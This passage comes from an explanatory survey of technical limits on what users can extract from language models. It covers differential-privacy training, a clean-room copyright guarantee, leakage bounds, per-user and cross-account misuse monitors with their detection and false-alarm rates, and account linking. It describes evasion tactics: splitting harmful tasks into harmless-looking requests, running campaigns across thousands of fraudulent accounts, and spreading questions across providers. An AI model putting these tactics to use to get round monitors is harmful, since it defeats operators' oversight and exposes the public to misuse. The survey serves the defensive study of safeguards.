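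Developers can also apply the guarantee to the model instead of its answers. Chen and colleagues explain that if developers add randomness only when the model writes, enough generated texts can eventually reveal any training item. Training the model with differential privacy gives a guarantee that covers any number of texts and still holds if developers release the model itself.

Private training limits how much one training item can change the probability of ending up with any particular model. Everything a user does with the model afterwards, including asking a billion questions and comparing the answers, is further processing of that one result. Processing a result cannot increase the likelihood ratio, so the same limit covers the whole series of queries.

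Cohen uses this to repair the copyright guarantee that his reconstruction theorem had shown to be too weak. He borrows the idea of a clean room from the software industry, where a team that wants to imitate a rival's product works from a description of what it does and never sees the product itself. His definition has three parts:

1. For a protected work c, remove c and everything derived from it from the training data, then train a model on the rest. This is the clean-room model for c.
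2. A user is β-blameless if, for every c, they would produce something substantially similar to c with the clean-room model with probability at most β. The same limit covers works that the training data never drew on.
3. A training method is (κ, β)-clean if every β-blameless user of the real model copies a protected work with probability at most κ.

The definition covers everything the user does with the model, over any number of prompts. Cohen proves that, under a mild assumption, the definition rules out methods like the one with biased coin flips, which let users copy works they know nothing about.

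His main theorem says that private training is clean if the dataset is "golden", meaning that at most one training item derives from any protected work. With N protected works represented in the data, the guarantee holds for

κ ≥ (e^ε · N + 1) · β + N · δ.

The proof bounds the probability of copying each work c separately. In a golden dataset, the training data for the real model and the clean-room model for c differ by at most one item. A user who copies c with probability at most β in the clean room therefore copies it with probability at most e^ε · β + δ with the real model. Summing this bound over N works and adding β for works outside the data gives the formula.

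Cohen illustrates the formula with ε = 5 and 200,000 works. Someone writing a wedding toast might accept a 10% risk of copying, for which Cohen puts the required β at about 10⁻⁶. The formula requires a much smaller β, because e⁵ times 200,000 is about 29.7 million. Even if δ is zero, β can be at most 0.1 divided by 29.7 million, or about 3.4 × 10⁻⁹. At β = 10⁻⁶, the bound on the risk would be about 30, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1. For Stephen King, who accepts a risk of only one in a billion, the formula requires a β of at most about 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁷, while the paper gives 10⁻¹⁵.

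The difference matters because Cohen conjectures that a conscientious user can achieve a β of about 10⁻⁶ or 10⁻⁹. A β of 10⁻⁹ limits the toast writer's risk to 3%, but a β of 10⁻⁶ gives no protection. A δ of one in a million also adds 20 percentage points to the bound.

Cohen thinks the factor N is far too pessimistic, because a photorealistic bird will never resemble the Cat in the Hat. If only 200 of the works could plausibly resemble the toast, the required β would be about 3.4 × 10⁻⁶, which is within the range he thinks possible.

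The factor between the clean room and reality stays fixed however many queries the user makes, but the risk itself can grow. Someone who asks for a thousand toasts has more chances to copy a work by accident, even in the clean room, so their β is higher. At ε = 5 and δ = 0, a user who could extract a particular work from the real model 99% of the time would also have to produce it at least 0.67% of the time with a model that never saw it. For a long text that the user doesn't already know, this is practically impossible.

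Chen and colleagues concluded from their experiments that using private training to guarantee near access-freeness makes models perform much worse. But they point out that Vyas and colleagues report guarantees ranging from about 10 to 1,000, and that it is unclear whether private training with such a loose limit would perform worse.

Cohen calls it hopeless to build a golden dataset large enough to train a general-purpose model from scratch. He thinks a dataset of tens of thousands of items, enough to fine-tune an existing model, is feasible but expensive. The guarantee would then cover the fine-tuning data but not what the model learned before. Nobody, including the user, can check whether the user is blameless.

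For AI safety, the users to worry about are often at fault themselves, but the inequality doesn't depend on their intentions. For any user and any result, one training item changes the probability of that result by at most a factor of e^ε, plus δ.

### Knowledge spread over many items

The golden condition is necessary because the factor grows with the number of training items removed. If removing a piece of content means removing m items, the factor is e^(mε). At ε = 5, this is about 22,000 for two items and 5 × 10²¹ for ten. Cohen agrees with critics that copies, parodies and excerpts of a work undermine the guarantee if the developers have not accounted for them.

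Developers can look for copies of a novel, but knowledge is much harder to isolate. The chemistry needed to make a poison appears in thousands of textbooks, papers and lecture notes. A clean-room model would lack that knowledge only if all of them were left out of its training data. Otherwise, the guarantee would allow the real model to reveal it freely. Private training is designed to let a model learn what many items have in common while hiding what is peculiar to one. It could protect a formula that appears only in one laboratory's leaked notebook, but not one that a chemist could derive from the standard literature.

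The same distinction applies to deliberate sabotage. Private training limits what an attacker can achieve by adding one document to the training data, though this limit weakens exponentially as the attacker adds more documents. Private training doesn't limit what a developer can do by altering the model after training.

It also doesn't help in the pay example, because the assistant looks up the salaries when someone asks instead of learning them in training. The operator would have to add noise to the averages and keep a single privacy budget for all the answers.

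### Limits on what a user can work out

The pay example suggests a more direct goal, which is to limit what a user can infer from all the answers together. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, define such a limit without reference to a benign model. They start from a forbidden question and the user's beliefs about its answer. If the user gives a harmful answer probability b before the conversation and a afterwards, the leakage is

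a · log(a/b),

summed over all harmful answers. The logarithm measures how much the belief has grown, and the factor a gives more weight to beliefs the user ends up holding strongly. A rise from 10% to 90% therefore counts a hundred times as much as a rise from 0.1% to 0.9%, although both are ninefold.

The measure does not count growing confidence in harmless answers. A user who becomes convinced that a wrong recipe for a poison is correct has learned nothing forbidden, but mutual information, the usual measure of leakage, could count this as a failure.

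The guarantee limits the expected leakage for the worst combination of prompts and prior beliefs. If each reply on its own leaks at most ε, Glukhov and colleagues prove that k replies in separate conversations leak at most

k · ε + (a term for how the replies depend on each other).

The second term is zero if, given the true answer to the forbidden question, the replies are independent or fully determined.

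In the pay example, the leak comes from that term. Suppose the forbidden question is what the departed employee earned. Either average alone reveals little about this if the user knows nothing about the other nine salaries. But once the employee's pay is fixed, each average determines the other, so the replies are as dependent as possible. The theorem correctly allows for a large leak, but it doesn't help the operator prevent one, because to use the bound the operator would have to know how strongly the answers to every possible set of questions depend on each other.

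Glukhov and colleagues also describe a system that limits leakage to ε per reply. It is based on randomised response, a survey technique for sensitive questions. The system returns the model's reply with probability t and an empty one otherwise, where t is ε divided by the most that any single reply could leak.

A small example shows how severe this is. Suppose the forbidden question has four equally likely answers, and some prompt would make the model reveal the right one. That reply leaks 2 bits, because it raises the user's belief in the right answer from 25% to 100%. If the operator allows 1 bit over 100 queries and the replies don't depend on each other, ε is 0.01 bits and t is 0.5%. Over those 100 queries, the user receives half a reply on average. Allowing 10,000 queries under the same 1-bit total would not raise that average, because t would fall in proportion.

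The limit is also an average, so complete disclosure can sometimes occur within it. A user who sends the revealing prompt 100 times has a 39% chance of getting at least one real reply, and then knows the answer for certain. The expected leakage is still 0.79 bits, which is within the limit.

Glukhov and colleagues prove that some loss of usefulness is unavoidable. With randomised response, a harmless user's benefit from the model falls to a fraction t of what it was. For any system that meets the limit, they give an upper bound on how much a harmless user can learn. The bound is low when that user wants to know much the same thing as the malicious one, unless the replies also reveal information about permissible answers. A toxicology student and a poisoner may ask the same questions, and a rule that depends only on what the answers reveal has to treat them alike.

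The guarantee requires the operator to list the forbidden questions and their harmful answers, and to anticipate what users might already believe. Those beliefs matter because someone who is missing only one detail of a harmful answer can complete it from a reply that would reveal nothing to anyone else.

### Monitors that judge accumulated requests

A monitor is a separate program, usually another language model, that reads the traffic and flags misuse. It can take a user's history into account without withholding most replies, but it provides a detection rate measured on particular tests rather than a bound.

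Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, studied monitors that follow a single user. A monitor that reads only the latest requests loses earlier ones as new ones arrive, so Brown and colleagues scored every request for suspicion and kept up to 30 of the most suspicious, however old. A language model then judged the user from the whole collection.

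The performance measure, AUC, is the chance that a monitor ranks a random harmful case above a random harmless one, where 0.5 is guessing. With Llama-3-70B as the judge, the collection raised AUC from 0.71 to 0.86. With a smaller model fine-tuned for this purpose, AUC rose only from 0.76 to 0.79. False alarms increased considerably when harmful requests made up a small share of a user's traffic, as they would for most people who misuse a system they also use for other things.

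More recent monitors detect more. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) tested 17 monitor configurations on about 6,200 simulated conversations with AI agents. In some, the user split a harmful task into requests that looked harmless. The table shows results for these split tasks with the model Gemma 4 as the monitor, at settings that flagged at most 10% of harmless conversations.

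| What the monitor does | Harmful tasks flagged | First flag at the right time |
|---|---|---|
| Judges the agent's latest message alone | 78% | 33% |
| Reads everything and judges the requests together | 96% | 17% |
| Reads everything and judges the agent's latest action | 94% | 43% |
| Picks out suspicious passages, then judges those | 93% | 50% |

A flag counts as well timed if it comes after the agent first commits to something harmful and no later than the step that completes the task. Almost all the badly timed flags came too early, often at preparatory steps that did no direct harm. An early flag may still prevent harm, but it interrupts people before they have done anything wrong. The timing figures are optimistic because Pramod and colleagues chose the best threshold on the test data itself. With thresholds fixed in advance, the share of well-timed flags fell by about 12 percentage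 points on average.

Refusals caused further false alarms. Even when the agent refused at the first harmful step, so no harm followed, monitors that judged the agent's actions flagged 28% to 48% of the conversations with most models. Pramod and colleagues describe a monitor as a surveillance mechanism over users, and warn against treating their headline figures as evidence that these monitors are ready to control real traffic.

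A false-alarm rate of 10% would be impractical. If one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, a million conversations would include 100 harmful ones. A monitor that catches 95% of those would also flag about 100,000 harmless conversations, so only about one flag in a thousand would be correct.

The data are also limited because a single model wrote every agent message and simulated every tool. Pramod and colleagues caution that good results are not evidence of robustness to an adversary who tries to evade the monitor.

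### Linking accounts and providers

Transcript budgets and per-user monitors both depend on knowing which requests come from the same person. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) cites an Anthropic report of a campaign that used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. With a budget of 20 bits per account, such a campaign would have 480,000 bits in total. Private training avoids this problem because its guarantee covers all users together.

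One way to link accounts is to look for related requests. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues built a monitor that does this as requests arrive (*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, 2026). An ordinary monitor first scores how suspicious each request is. The software then groups requests from all accounts by how similar their content is. If a group collects enough suspicious material, or a single request scores high enough, a language model reads the most suspicious items together and decides whether they belong to one harmful project.

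They hid simulated cyberattacks among ordinary traffic, with 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one. The monitor caught 65.8% of attacks while refusing something in 1.47% of harmless conversations. At the same false alarm rate, an ordinary monitor that checked one conversation at a time caught 55%. When the ratio was ten to one, the new monitor caught 81% to 87% of attacks, with false alarms in 2.4% to 3.1% of conversations, while the ordinary one caught 75% with false alarms in 2.7%. Because the second, slower review is rare, about 99% of traffic had almost no delay.

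The advantage is moderate and shrinks as harmless traffic grows. A test with 272 harmful conversations would include 27,200 harmless ones, of which the monitor would interrupt about 400. On a real service, harmful conversations are probably much rarer than one in a hundred.

Khilar explains why linking accounts by their requests has a limit that no better monitor can overcome. His subject is distillation, in which someone trains a copy of a model on its answers, but the argument applies to any coordinated use. Suppose that in a fraction π of weeks, some group of ordinary users behaves exactly like the harmful group. A monitor that catches the harmful group with probability d also flags the innocent one with probability d, so it raises a false alarm in at least a fraction π · d of weeks. If the operator tolerates false alarms in at most a fraction α of weeks, then

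d ≤ α/π.

If α = 1% and such a group appears in one week out of ten, no monitor can catch more than 10% of harmful campaigns. A chemistry class working through the same problem sheet could be such a group.

If the harmful group differs slightly from ordinary users, a monitor can eventually detect it. Detection takes about ln(1/α)/D weeks on average, where D is the KL divergence between the monitor's weekly data with the campaign and without it. At α = 1% and D = 0.1 nats, this takes 46 weeks, which is too late for many kinds of harm.

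Khilar tested several monitors on real chat traffic with simulated campaigns added. On weeks he had not used to develop the method, the monitors caught simple campaigns in 86% to 100% of weeks, with about 2% false alarms. But colluding accounts made up 14% to 50% of all accounts in these tests. At shares of 2.5% or less, he found no monitor that was both reliable and effective, and 50 accounts among 100,000 would be a share of 0.05%.

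The monitors also flagged legitimate customers as a distillation campaign. When a simulated team evaluated the model on a standard set of mathematics questions from three or ten accounts, one monitor flagged the activity in about 80% of weeks, as often as it flagged actual distillation.

Requests are more useful for finding the rest of a campaign's accounts when the operator has already linked some of them. Given 30% of a campaign's accounts, for instance from payment records, Khilar's method recovered 96% to 100% of the campaign's accounts. This assumed that the operator knew the campaign's size and had ideal thresholds.

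Better identification of users would make budgets and monitors more effective, but operators would have to keep a long history, or at least a running total, for each person, and anonymous use would become difficult for everyone. Mistakes in identification would also affect people who have done nothing suspicious. If an operator treats everyone behind one network address as one user, as in Khilar's data, students in the same hall of residence share a budget and a suspicion score.

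A user can also take different questions to different companies. Each company then sees a short, harmless series, and each transcript budget starts from zero. If two companies allow 20 bits each and use comparable benign models, the combined limit is 40 bits, the same as for two accounts at one company. To enforce a single limit, the companies would have to agree on how to identify users and exchange their running totals. A shared monitor would also need access to the requests themselves, so the companies would have to share private conversations. Neither measure would cover questions that people put to models on their own computers.
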